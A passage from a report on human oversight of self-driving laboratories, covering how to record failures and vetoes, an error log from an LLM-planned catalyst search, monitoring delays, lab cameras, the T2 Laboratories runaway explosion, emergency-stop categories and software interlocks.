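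Treating failures as missing is usually the best default, but it can bias the planner. Suppose that RAISE's image software had more trouble outlining flatter droplets. Failures would then be more common at low contact angles, where the target was, and a planner that ignored them would keep returning to mixtures it could not measure. Xu and colleagues' account of the problem includes such cases, where whether a result goes missing depends on the result itself. A laboratory should therefore record where failures happen, even if it gives the planner no value for them.

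Vetoes are almost never random either, because scientists strike the runs that they think will be dangerous, wasteful or poor. A laboratory could record the different cases like this:

| Why there is no result | What to give the planner | When it can propose the run again |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement failed and nobody knows why | No value | After a limited number of retries |
| The instrument had a confirmed fault | No value | Once someone has repaired it |
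| The machine cannot make the mixture | A corrected search range | Never on this equipment |
| The conditions caused the experiment to fail | A failure in the feasibility model, with no value for the objective | When the model considers success likely enough |
| A person struck the run for safety | A block on the unsafe conditions, with no value | After someone approves an amendment |
| A person expected a poor result | A temporary block on this run, with no value | After a set number of new results |

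None of these entries contains an invented measurement. The last two also keep a scientist's judgement separate from the data, so anyone who later disagrees can remove the block without working out which results are real. A safety block may have to cover more than the struck run. If the solvent in the temperature example is dangerous at 90 °C, someone should also have removed the 110 °C run.

### Whether human edits slow the search

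One objection to intervention is that people may strike the most useful runs. A planner sometimes chooses an odd condition because the model is uncertain there, and a scientist who expects a poor result may think the choice is a mistake. If scientists always remove such runs, the model stays uncertain about those conditions and the scientists' expectations go untested. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) mentions a hypothesis that experts slow later progress because they tend to change only one or two variables at a time.

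There is some evidence that the timing of expert input matters. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) summarises work by Kanarik and colleagues, who found that expert knowledge helped the search early on but that the algorithm was more efficient alone later. That seems plausible, since a scientist brings knowledge from outside the campaign and the model starts with very little data. After forty runs, the model's data may be a better guide to this particular problem than the scientist's knowledge.

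Expert knowledge can also do harm from the start. Weichert, Ernis and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, tried to design a plastic containing recycled material. In 25 experiments, engineers had found two recipes that met all the requirements. The researchers gave an optimiser extra information from past experiments and material data sheets, which turned a four-ingredient problem into one with eleven dimensions. At first, the optimiser found no recipe with a chance of being both stiff and tough enough. When the researchers removed the extra information, it proposed more acceptable recipes than the engineers had.

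Weichert and colleagues judged the optimiser's recipes with a model fitted to earlier experiments rather than by making the plastics. They had also built the expert knowledge into the planner before the search began, so the study did not test queue editing. They identified complexity as the problem. Striking a run does not add dimensions to the search, but giving the planner five more material properties halfway through a campaign might.

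Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, studied a setup closer to on-the-loop oversight. Their planner never waited for the expert. At each step there was a small chance, 10% in one setting, that a simulated expert would compare three pairs of candidates. The planner learned the expert's preferences from these comparisons and added them to its score.

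This occasional advice improved the search on all four mathematical test problems when the model was a Gaussian process, but made it worse on one of them when the model was a neural network. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the planner gave the expert's opinion the same weight throughout, and they recommend reducing that weight as real data accumulate. The results probably overstate how much human experts would help, because the simulated expert preferred whichever candidate was closer to the true answer, information that real scientists do not have.

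Other methods reduce the expert's influence automatically. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) adds a term that grows with the square of the step number to the uncertainty of the expert's preferences, so the expert's influence eventually fades. If nothing else changes, the term is 16 times larger at step 20 than at step 5. The method also has what its developers call a no-harm guarantee, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation even if the expert's advice is deliberately bad.

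The guarantee holds only "in the long run", which is a serious limitation for a campaign of 27 runs, since bad advice could spoil most of them before its influence faded. The guarantee also depends on that fading, so it would not cover a permanent veto. If a scientist struck the best condition this way, later data would not bring it back. This is a good reason to let vetoes based on expectation expire, while safety vetoes should stay until somebody reviews them.

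Intervention is most justified when people know something the planner cannot learn from its data. In RAISE, the operator knew that the equipment could not make 60% ethanol, and the experimentalist found the shifted backlight. A better acquisition function would not have revealed either problem. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) separate proposing a run from selecting it, so an AI agent can override a suggestion without changing the model behind it. A human veto can work the same way. Their agent can also change the search range or the objective during a campaign, which is closer to an amendment, and they found this useful when the requirements changed partway through.

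People may also catch errors in an AI planner's reasoning. *La Agente Óptima* summarises a 2026 catalysis experiment by Andrew Cooper's group, in which language models and a team of chemists were each allowed 160 experiments. One model concentrated on a narrow set of formulations and made errors that only human inspection revealed. The chemists explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs by the language model. But their reasoning took 34.7 hours, compared with about one hour for the agent, which also ran experiments twice as fast. The chemists were planning a whole campaign, and correcting an AI planner's campaign should take them less time.

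Intervention took time in RAISE as well. The session lasted 2 hours and 38 minutes and included 31 attempted measurements, counting five outside the main campaign. The measurements would have taken roughly half an hour at the platform's usual rate of about one a minute. The rest of the time presumably went on writing and repairing the program, reviewing results and waiting for approvals. That was a reasonable use of time because it removed three false values, but it would not have been if the operator had only been approving routine runs.

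None of these studies measures what happens when people strike runs from the queue of a working laboratory. A laboratory could test this by carrying out a random sample of the safe, cheap runs that scientists struck because they expected poor results. If those runs usually turned out badly, the vetoes were saving time, but if they did as well as the planner had predicted, the scientists should probably strike fewer.

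## How long people take to notice that a campaign has gone wrong

In the contact-angle campaign, RAISE returned an error for each failed droplet measurement, but an experimentalist had to trace the errors to a shifted backlight. The earlier clogged-needle example was simpler because the scientist looked at the results at 07:00 and understood them at once. In a real campaign, an odd result can go unseen for days, and the first person to see it may not know what it means.

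The most detailed record of such errors comes from the catalysis experiment mentioned in the previous section, which Andrew Cooper's group ran at the University of Liverpool. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues compared a language model with a team of chemists in 2026 and logged the model's mistakes batch by batch.

### A catalyst search and its error log

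The aim was to find the mixture that gives off the most hydrogen under artificial sunlight. Each mixture could contain up to 10 of 25 ingredients (13 liquids and 12 powders). A mobile robot carried the vials between stations that filled them, sealed them, lit them and measured the hydrogen. The planner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose 16 mixtures at a time.

The model planned the first 23 batches. The chemists and the model then each had ten more batches, or 160 experiments, starting from the same data. The model also made a second full attempt at its ten batches, and the researchers repeated the last four batches of its first attempt with new instructions, bringing the total to 912 experiments. The researchers then measured each winning mixture 15 times. The chemists' mixture averaged 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour, and the model's two averaged 117 and 103.

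*La Agente Óptima* reports that the chemists spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning. This is the sum of the entries in their time log, many of which are for meetings of two to four people. The total is correct if each entry already counts everyone present. If the entries are the lengths of the meetings, the real figure is about 87 person-hours.

The error log records the batch in which each of the model's mistakes appeared, but not when anybody noticed it. The table below combines the log's main entries with a detector fault that Yeow and colleagues describe separately. The last column, calculated from the batch size, gives upper limits because a mistake need not spoil every mixture in a batch.

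| Problem | First sign | Correction | Experiments affected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model took a platinum salt for pure platinum | Before batch 1 | None in the log | All that the model planned |
| One batch was a copy of the previous one | Batch 13 | The next batch | 16 |
| The model misread the effect of a surfactant | Summary after batch 15 | The model's own summary after batch 19 | 64 |
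| The hydrogen detector saturated | Sample 142 | People shortened the lighting time after batch 20 | 178 |
| The model forgot the best platinum volume | Summary after batch 29 | None before the run ended | 64 |
| The same lapse in the repeated batches | Batch 30, then batch 33 | The model's own summary after batch 30; none for batch 33 | 32 |

People had to recognise the model's mistakes as errors and work out which experiments they had affected, although the model sometimes dropped a false conclusion by itself. *La Agente Óptima* therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes the mistakes as silent errors that only human inspection caught. After batch 15, for example, the model described a "flat optimum plateau" around its preferred mixture, although halving the surfactant had cut the hydrogen by almost half. Four batches later, the model's summary correctly described the lower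 amount as strongly detrimental.

The platinum mistake lasted longest. Only about 40% of the salt's mass is platinum, so the mixtures contained less platinum than the model assumed. When the researchers restarted the model from the beginning 20 times, it tried to calculate the platinum content in seven of those runs and only occasionally got it right. The data would not have looked wrong, because the robot dispensed the volumes the model specified. A chemist could have found the mistake by reading the model's reasoning before the first batch. The chemists later got better results by adding more of the platinum solution, but that alone doesn't prove how much the mistake had affected the earlier results.

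The copied batch would have been easy to miss for a different reason. The model had instructions to repeat some experiments to measure noise, so a repeated mixture was often deliberate. A rule that flagged every duplicate would have raised many false alarms, but a rule that flagged any batch with no new mixtures would have caught batch 13 before the robot filled any vials.

### The saturated detector

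A gas chromatograph measured the hydrogen in each vial. It draws a peak for each gas, and the area under the peak gives the amount. Too much hydrogen saturated the detector and split the top of the peak in two. The first visible split was in sample 142, in batch 9 if the samples are numbered in order. The researchers acted on the problem after batch 20, 178 samples later.

Most of those 178 results were probably sound, because only mixtures above about 8.75 micromoles per millilitre saturated the detector. But those were the best mixtures, and telling them apart mattered most for planning. The researchers cut the lighting time from 60 minutes to 15 and suggested that the model use the next three batches to remeasure the best mixtures, so 48 experiments served mainly to connect the old results to the new ones.

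The model received only the peak areas, so it could not have detected the split. A person who opened the chromatogram for sample 142 could have seen it, but Yeow and colleagues do not say whether anyone did at the time. They may have noticed the problem only after batch 20, or noticed it earlier and waited for a convenient point to change the method. The 178 samples therefore span the whole period from the first visible sign to the correction, and nobody can tell how much of that was a delay in noticing.

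The robot's dispensing errors came to light much sooner. Of 143 powder doses, 40 were wrong by at least 0.2 milligrams, a full step on the planner's scale. Only 13 of 4,526 liquid doses were wrong by a full step or more. After every batch, the laboratory sent the model both the planned amounts and the amounts each vial had actually received. The model could then allow for a bad dose when it planned the next batch, even if no person had noticed the error. This worked because the laboratory had decided in advance to record the actual amounts, but it had made no similar decision about the shape of the peaks.

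### Noticing an error and fixing its cause

After batch 29 of its first 160-experiment attempt, the model lost track of its best result and went back to 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution, which had been best under the old lighting time. Under the shorter lighting time, the best mixture contained 1.25 millilitres. The error affected the last four batches, or 40% of the budget.

The researchers went back to the saved state and reran those four batches with new instructions. The software could restore an earlier point in the campaign and remove everything after it, so the false conclusion was easy to erase, but the 64 experiments had already been run. In the repeat, batches 30 and 33 had the wrong platinum volume again. The error log lists the same two causes for both failures: the limited amount of text the model could take into account and a data-analysis tool that did not run properly.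 Noticing the error had been enough to justify stopping the campaign, but the new instructions fixed neither cause.

People monitored the model's second full attempt. Its analysis failed in four of the ten batches (28, 31, 32 and 33), and someone restarted the batch each time. The log doesn't record how long these interventions took. Despite the monitoring, this attempt didn't produce a better catalyst and ended with 103 micromoles an hour. That could easily be chance, since there were so few attempts and the model gives different answers to the same prompt. Still, a campaign can run without visible errors and search in the wrong place.

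### Alert, attention and diagnosis

The veto delay $D$ has four parts:

$$D = t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{attention}} + t_{\text{diagnosis}} + t_{\text{action}}.$$

The delay between a fault and the machine's response to a person's command has four parts. The first lasts from the start of the fault until it produces a visible sign, such as an error message or an odd result. The second lasts until a person looks at that sign, and the third until that person correctly works out what is wrong. The fourth covers choosing a command, sending it and waiting for the machine to respond.

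A person does not always need all four. Someone who sees two strange results in a row can pause the queue on suspicion alone and work out the cause afterwards, which removes $t_{\text{diagnosis}}$ from the delay. If the results turn out to be real, the laboratory will have sat idle unnecessarily. Deciding which runs to remove, or what to tell the planner about them, requires a diagnosis. Supervisors who are unsure should pause first, provided that the samples can wait.

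None of the laboratory studies described so far measures the full veto delay, and most give a time for only one part or none. The A-Lab sends a message when a rack jams, but Sisson's account does not include how long students take to respond. In Toronto, chemists later confirmed the failed sample transfers that the agent had flagged, but it is unknown how long a person took to see the flags. The gaps between the researcher's messages in Liu and colleagues' study do not show how long the researcher took to notice a problem, since people can write a message without checking the data.

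Software can shorten $t_{\text{alert}}$ without changing the rest of the delay. The agent in *La Agente Óptima* runs each campaign as a background program that sends regular signals that it is still working. A monitor filters these signals and wakes the agent when something needs a decision. It also copies the same events to the user's screen, but a user who is asleep will not see them until morning.

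The number of experiments affected by the same delay also depends on the pace of the campaign. *La Agente Óptima* reports a flow-chemistry campaign with 23 experiments in five days, roughly one every five hours. An eight-hour gap in attention would affect one or two of these experiments. At RAISE's pace of about one droplet a minute, the same gap could affect up to 480, if the campaign were long enough and the liquids lasted. A laboratory that speeds up its machines without changing how often people check them will lose more runs to each fault that raises no alarm.

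Any laboratory could measure its veto delay with a simple test. Someone could replace a sample with plain solvent at a random time, without telling the person on duty, and record when the odd result appears, when that person opens it, when they identify the right cause and when the queue stops. Repeating this on a dozen nights would give the laboratory a better estimate than any of the published campaigns. The fault should be harmless, and staff should know that such tests happen but not when they will happen.

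### People who watch automation

Psychologists studied this problem with simulators long before self-driving laboratories existed. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to do three flight tasks at once. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system failed to react, and the volunteers had to step in.

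The volunteers caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only job was to watch the gauges did well in both conditions. The difference seems to arise because people with other work to do learn to look away from a system that behaves consistently.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found the same effect in experts and beginners, mainly when people were doing several tasks at once, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it. This matters for laboratories because the person supervising a campaign is usually an expert with other work to do.

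The result probably transfers to a scientist who keeps a dashboard open while writing a paper. Someone who has seen thirty good runs will look less carefully at the thirty-first. The detection rates are unlikely to transfer, because the simulator gave people only a short time to react to each failure, while a bad measurement stays in the record. A scientist who misses it at 15:00 can still find it at 17:00, so in a laboratory inattention is more likely to delay detection than to prevent it. The error can go unnoticed permanently if the measurement looks plausible and nobody has a reason to recheck it.

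The attention experiments are almost no help in estimating how long a sleeping scientist takes to notice a problem, because the scientist will notice nothing until an alarm wakes them or morning comes. Response times from process control rooms would also be a loose guide, since operators there are on shift and close to a console when an alarm sounds. These times could help estimate how long an awake scientist takes to act on a clear message, but they would leave out the time spent waking up, finding a laptop and logging in.

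### How often to look

For a silent fault, the delay depends mainly on when somebody next looks at the data. Suppose a fault is equally likely to start at any time of day and remains visible until someone checks. If the gaps between checks over 24 hours are $L_1$, $L_2$ and so on, the average wait is

$$\frac{L_1^2 + L_2^2 + \dots}{2 \times 24} \text{ hours}.$$

The gaps are squared because more faults begin in a long gap and they go unnoticed for longer. A scientist who checks at 09:00 and 17:00 leaves gaps of 8 and 16 hours, so the average wait is 6.7 hours. Adding a third check at 23:00 reduces the average to 4.2 hours and the longest possible wait from 16 hours to 10. At 40 minutes per run, the extra check would save about four runs per fault.

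This assumes that every look reveals the fault. If each look has only an even chance of doing so, three looks a day give an average wait of about 12 hours, which is longer than the wait with two looks that never miss. An even chance is optimistic for a fault like the saturated detector, because somebody who checks only the table of peak areas will miss it every time. Spending ten minutes on the raw data twice a day may therefore be more useful than glancing at a summary every few hours.

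The chemists' time log, which runs from 23 March to 10 April 2026, has no entries for the six days from 31 March to Easter Sunday, 5 April. The team had chosen its seventh batch before the break and reviewed the results on 6 and 7 April, so a silent fault in that batch might have gone unnoticed for a week. The fault could not have affected the eighth batch, because the chemists had not yet planned that batch. If the model had been planning during those six days, it could have kept planning experiments from the bad data.

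### Cameras in the laboratory

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also from Cooper's group, describes a set of cameras connected to a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images. The system checks the room for people without lab coats, people who are no longer upright and may have had an accident, and places that are too hot.

Ordinary software first locates the people in the picture and estimates how far away they are. The vision-language model then answers questions about them, such as whether a person is wearing a lab coat or standing up. Separate infrared cameras monitor places the laboratory has chosen in advance, such as a hotplate, and trigger an alert when the temperature goes above a set limit. For a suspected fire or accident, Chemist Eye messages the staff on Slack and uses the model to choose where to send the mobile robots to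 keep them out of the way. It plays a spoken warning to anyone without a lab coat. If several things happen at once, it prioritizes fires, then medical emergencies, then missing lab coats.

The published version gives an accuracy of 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding what to do about them. *Chemist Eye*, the preprint of the same work (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), gave 97% for spotting hazards, so it matters which version a quoted figure comes from. The researchers recorded data in a Liverpool laboratory with three mobile robots and replayed it in simulation. For the lab-coat test in the preprint, they sorted 2,000 images by hand and tried several ways of asking the question. Testing this way was safe, but it could not show how people respond to the system's messages.

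An accuracy of 88% is hard to convert into a veto delay because it does not measure time or, by itself, separate missed hazards from false alarms. If a camera checked a properly dressed person once a minute for eight hours and was wrong 12% of the time, it would give about 58 false warnings, and people would soon start ignoring them. Checking several images before each warning would help, but it would also delay the warning, and a camera with a poor view may make the same mistake in every image.

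When the room is empty at night, the lab-coat and fall checks have nothing to detect, so only the temperature alert is useful. It depends on where people have pointed the infrared cameras and what limit they have set. The tests used 55 °C because a hotplate can safely reach that temperature and a human body cannot. In a working laboratory, that limit would set off an alarm during any reaction meant to run at 80 °C. A higher limit would avoid this but give a later warning. If the scheduler supplied the planned temperature of each run, the limit could follow that instead.

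Chemist Eye protects privacy by not storing camera images in normal operation. The picture it can attach to a Slack message is a map that shows people as anonymous markers. A colleague who gets the message knows where to go, but has to visit the laboratory or open a live camera to find out what happened. This trade-off seems fair when the system monitors people, but if a robot dropped a vial at 03:00, a short recording would make the diagnosis much quicker.

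A camera can catch more if its software is given the protocol to check against. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception for Laboratory Safety*, gave a vision-language model the safety rules for each step of a written protocol and had it compare them with videos of molecular biology work. The missing rate, presumably the share of expected findings the model left out, fell from 65% with video alone to 33.75%. A supervisor still could not rely on a monitor that leaves out about a third of what it should report.

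Neither approach would have revealed the errors in the catalyst search. On camera, the robot would have filled and moved its vials normally while the model used the wrong platinum volume, and the split peak appeared only in the chromatograph's data. A simple rule that flagged any hydrogen reading above 8.75 would have found the saturation once somebody knew the detector's limit. The chemists did notice by eye that some mixtures changed physical state in the vial, which was useful information the model lacked. The researchers could have paused the campaign to add it, but they chose not to because they wanted a fair comparison.

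## When a reaction moves faster than its operators

The catalyst search in Liverpool lost dozens of experiments to errors that nobody caught in time, but nothing dangerous was building up in the vials. With some reactions, operators have only minutes to act. One of the better-documented timelines comes from T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, where a reactor exploded on 19 December 2007 while people were trying to control it.

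T2 was an industrial plant, not an autonomous laboratory. People chose every batch, and an operator ran each step from a control room. But the operator was awake, could see the temperature on a screen and knew about the problem at least ten minutes before the explosion. Most laboratories can't expect that much supervision and warning at night.

### Ten minutes in Jacksonville

T2 made a petrol additive in a reactor of about 9,300 litres. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in the solvent diglyme, giving off hydrogen and heat. The timeline below comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The operator died in the explosion, so the Board inferred several of his actions from the plant's normal procedure.

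| Time | Temperature | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 07:30 | Not given | The operator began the batch, T2's 175th |
| About 11:00 | Not given | He started heating the mixture |
| Not recorded | 99 °C | The sodium had melted, and he probably started the stirrer |
| Not recorded | 149 °C | He probably turned off the heating, but the reaction kept warming the mixture |
| Not recorded | 182 °C | He probably started the cooling, but the temperature kept rising |
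| 13:23 | Not known | At his request, a colleague phoned the two owners, who were off site, to report a cooling problem |
| Before 13:33 | Not known | One owner, a chemical engineer, went to the control room and then to the reactor, warned a worker that he expected a fire, waved people away and went back to the control room |
| 13:33 | Not known | The reactor burst and its contents exploded |

The explosion killed the owner and the operator in the control room, 15 metres from the reactor, and two workers who were leaving the area. It injured 32 people, 28 of them at neighbouring businesses. The Board estimated that the blast was equivalent to 1,400 pounds (about 640 kilograms) of TNT.

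The operators had few options. The current written procedures had no instructions for a loss of cooling. An earlier version had told operators to fully open the water supply valve and a manual bypass valve, but it is unknown whether anyone tried this. The site had a backup water source, but the operator could not reach it quickly. T2's staff had dealt with unexpected heating before and expected the chemical engineer to control it again, so they used some of the ten minutes to fetch him.

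The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, though it could not tell which part had failed. The cooling system had no backup, so a stuck valve, a blocked pipe, mineral scale in the cooling jacket or a faulty temperature reading could each have caused the failure. T2 ran its cooling parts until they broke, and the drain valve had already failed at least once.

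In the Board's view, the root cause was that T2 had not recognised that the reaction could run away. T2 had early warnings, as three of the first ten batches heated up unexpectedly and one of those ran away. It changed the recipe, continued production and later made the batches a third larger. One of its consultants had recommended a formal hazard study, but the Board found no evidence that T2 did one.

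By December 2007, T2 was making three batches a week. Cancelling the 176th batch would have saved some raw materials but would not have affected the 175th.

### Heat produced and heat removed

A reaction runs away when it produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it. The extra heat speeds up the reaction, which then produces even more heat. A simple balance describes the temperature $T$ of a stirred reactor:

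$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P(T) - UA\,(T - T_c).$$

Here $C$ is the heat capacity of the reactor and its contents, $P(T)$ is the heat that the reaction produces each second, $A$ is the area of the cooled wall, $U$ measures how easily heat passes through that wall, and $T_c$ is the temperature of the coolant. Heat removal rises linearly with the mixture's temperature. Heat production rises much more steeply and, as a rule of thumb, doubles with every 10 °C until the reactants begin to run out.

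Suppose a reaction produces 10 kilowatts at 60 °C and follows that rule. The coolant is at 20 °C, and a clean cooling jacket removes half a kilowatt for each degree that the reaction is hotter than the coolant.

| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed, clean jacket | Heat removed, half-blocked jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 5 kW | 15 kW | 7.5 kW |
| 60 °C | 10 kW | 20 kW | 10 kW |
| 70 °C | 20 kW | 25 kW | 12.5 kW |
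| 80 °C | 40 kW | 30 kW | 15 kW |

With a clean jacket, full cooling can bring the temperature down as long as the mixture is below a tipping point of just under 75 °C. Above that, the mixture gets hotter whatever the operator does with the coolant. If scale halves the jacket's performance, the tipping point falls to 60 °C. Cooling alone would then be unable to stop a batch at 65 °C from heating up, even though that temperature had been safe in every earlier batch.

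Reactor size also matters, because heat production depends on volume and heat removal on wall area. T2's chemist developed the process in about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, which needed no cooling and sometimes needed heating. The production reactor was over 9,000 times larger and, if it had been the same shape, would have had about a twentieth as much wall area per litre. Most self-driving laboratories work with millilitres, so they should have a much larger safety margin than T2 did, but that margin would shrink if someone scaled up a recipe the laboratory had found.

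The balance also shows how long people have if cooling fails completely. If the mixture is warming at $r$ degrees per minute when the cooling stops, and the rate doubles every 10 °C, the time until the temperature shoots up is

$$t = \frac{10}{r \ln 2} \approx \frac{14.4}{r} \text{ minutes}.$$

If a reaction initially heats at 1 °C per minute and that rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, operators have about 14 minutes before it runs away. The first 10 °C takes half of that time, and the next 10 °C takes half of the remainder. An operator who waits for a clear trend before acting has therefore used most of the available time. An alarm set 10 °C lower would double the time.

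In the clogged-needle example at the start of this report, a scientist who responded to an alarm in 16 minutes lost one or two runs. Here the same response would come too late. A queue loses roughly one more run for each run's worth of delay, but in a runaway, delay may do no harm until the tipping point and then destroy the whole laboratory.

T2's chemistry made this worse because the sodium also began to react with the solvent above about 199 °C, only 17 °C higher than the temperature at which operators normally started cooling. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had the recipe tested in small sealed cells, this second reaction heated the mixture at up to 1,300 °C per minute, raised the pressure by about 2,200 bar per minute and burst the cells.

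T2's reactor had a rupture disk, a plate that breaks at a chosen pressure to let gas escape. The disk was set to about 28 bar, and the reactor's rated maximum was about 41 bar. At the peak rate of pressure rise in the tests, the pressure would go from 28 to 41 bar in under half a second.

The Board thought that a disk of any size with that setting was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disk of the same size set to about 5 bar probably would have saved it. That disk would have opened during the first reaction, without a decision from anyone in the control room, and let the liquids boil off, taking heat and raw material with them.

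### Stopping the machine but not the reaction

Cutting all power to a hot reactor can make it more dangerous. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists loss of cooling and stirrer failure among the common causes of runaway reactions, and a button that switched off everything would cause both at once.

Without stirring, heat from the middle of the mixture takes longer to reach the cooled wall. Ingredients can also settle into separate layers and then react all at once when somebody restarts the stirrer. But stopping the stirrer might also have slowed T2's reaction, because its ingredients reacted fastest when evenly mixed. An operator could hardly have worked out in the time available whether the slower reaction would outweigh the slower cooling.

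A process can still be dangerous after it stops. In 1999, a tank of hydroxylamine exploded at Concept Sciences, a company in Pennsylvania, and killed five people. The distillation had already stopped, but the chemical left in the tank and pipes was probably too concentrated and too hot.

Machine builders distinguish several kinds of stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories.

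| Category | Power to the moving parts | What a robot arm carrying a vial would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Stop without control over how it comes to rest |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Slow down under control, then lose power |
| 2 | Stays on | Slow down under control, then hold its position under power |

Under the standard, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, and resetting the button must not restart the machine by itself. The better category depends on the risks. Category 0 removes power sooner, but an arm may stop more safely under category 1, which lets it brake under control.

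These categories were written for moving machinery, and a reaction can continue under all three. A laboratory therefore also needs to define a safe state for each process, a condition in which the equipment and materials can stay without further action. For a reaction that gives off heat, the heater and feed pumps should probably be off while the coolant, stirrer, ventilation and thermometers keep running, perhaps for hours. The emergency-stop circuit should leave those four on, and they may need backup power.

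A software pause guarantees much less, since it only holds back further commands. A hotplate that has already received its instructions may stay at 150 °C while the screen shows "paused". Bluesky's halt and Toronto's untested emergency stop have the same weakness.

Reaching a safe state is easier if the ingredients go in gradually. T2 loaded the sodium and the organic compound at the start, so all the energy was already in the reactor when the cooling failed. If a pump adds one ingredient slowly and it reacts as it arrives, stopping the pump stops most of the heat soon afterwards, so people can still veto a run after it has started. This doesn't work if the ingredient has built up unreacted, which can happen when the mixture is too cold or poorly stirred.

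### What Safe-SDL proposes

Some processes are too fast for a person to intervene. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of flash Joule heating, which brings a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such processes, the framework relies on automatic controls and equipment that limits the available energy.

One of those controls is a control barrier function. It starts from a safety margin $h$, which is positive while the system is safe and reaches zero at the limit. The controller then lets the margin shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. In its simplest form the rule is

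$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose the limit is 70 °C and $\gamma$ is 0.1 per minute. At 60 °C the margin is 10 degrees, so the temperature may rise by at most 1 °C per minute. At 69 °C it may rise by only 0.1 °C per minute. If the planner asks for faster heating, the controller makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the rule.

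This interlock tightens gradually and seems well suited to a planner that asks for too much heat. It would have been little use at T2, where the cooling did not work, because the method assumes, as *Safe-SDL* acknowledges, that the controls can still influence the temperature. In the heat-balance example, a limit of 80 °C would be useless even with a clean jacket, because the reaction produces 40 kilowatts of heat at that temperature and the jacket removes 30. With the half-blocked jacket, 70 °C is also too high. Whoever sets the limit has to assume some loss of cooling or provide another way to stop the reaction, such as a vent or a quenching chemical.

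Before each step, the framework also reserves the equipment, simulates the step and tests the predicted path against the safety limits. It then runs the step under observation and confirms the result. The scheme borrows from databases, including the rollback of failed operations. Many physical steps can't be rolled back, so the checks before them matter most.

In *Safe-SDL*'s main example, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command, and the planner spreads the addition over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but does not name the laboratory or the reaction, or include measured data. Version 1.0 of the framework leaves deployment results to later versions. For now, the example is better read as an illustration of the method than as evidence that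 it has prevented an accident.

A simulation also can predict only the reactions that somebody has put into it. T2's owners probably did not know that sodium could react violently with their solvent, so a model built on their knowledge would not have included the reaction that destroyed the plant.

I would be more sceptical of the framework's rule for giving a laboratory more autonomy.

 

A system can move from constant human monitoring to working alone within fixed limits after enough runs without an incident, typically hundreds. But 300 clean runs are still compatible with an incident rate of 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for spoiled measurements, but not for explosions like the one at T2 Laboratories, which happened on the 175th batch.

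### Checks tested at a Vancouver laboratory

The evidence is better for simpler interlocks that stop robots from breaking things. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes software for the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The software intercepts each command and checks it against 15 rules. Eleven would apply in most laboratories, including one against moving an arm into a device whose door is closed. The other four are specific to the Hein Lab, including one that requires solids to go into a container before liquids. After each command, the software reads the devices' actual state and stops the experiment if it differs from the expected state.

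The researchers first broke every rule on purpose, using a simulator and a test bench with cheap robot arms and mock-up equipment, some made of cardboard, and RABIT detected all the violations. They then asked a colleague to add the kind of mistakes an inexperienced programmer might make to the experiment scripts. RABIT caught every mistake involving the dosing device's door but missed a collision between two arms. The arms used separate coordinate systems, and converting between them gave an average error of 3 centimetres. To prevent such collisions, the team let only one arm move at a time or gave each arm its own space behind a virtual wall.

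The basic checks added about 0.03 seconds, so they can block a bad command long before a person could react. Checking an arm's whole path in the simulator added about two seconds, mostly because of the simulator's graphical display.

RABIT stops the experiment when it detects a violation, as the Hein Lab wanted. Wattoo and colleagues warn that stopping can itself be dangerous, for example if an arm stops while holding a volatile substance and somebody bumps into it. RABIT stops the experiment by raising an error in the script, so a hotplate that was already on would presumably stay on, though its own temperature limit would still apply. None of the tests involved a runaway reaction.

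### Accidents in autonomous laboratories

The clearest record of physical damage also comes from the Hein Lab, and the damage is minor. The glass door of a dosing device has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it before the arm moved in. The A-Lab's jammed racks and spilled samples are comparable.

*Safe-SDL* lists more serious incidents, including reactions that overwhelmed their cooling, robot collisions, mix-ups that combined incompatible reagents, and lapses in biological containment. It does not name the laboratories or say how often the incidents occurred, so nobody can check the list or calculate a rate from it. It also describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system carried on to the next steps and produced a useless mixture.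 The failure was mainly scientific.

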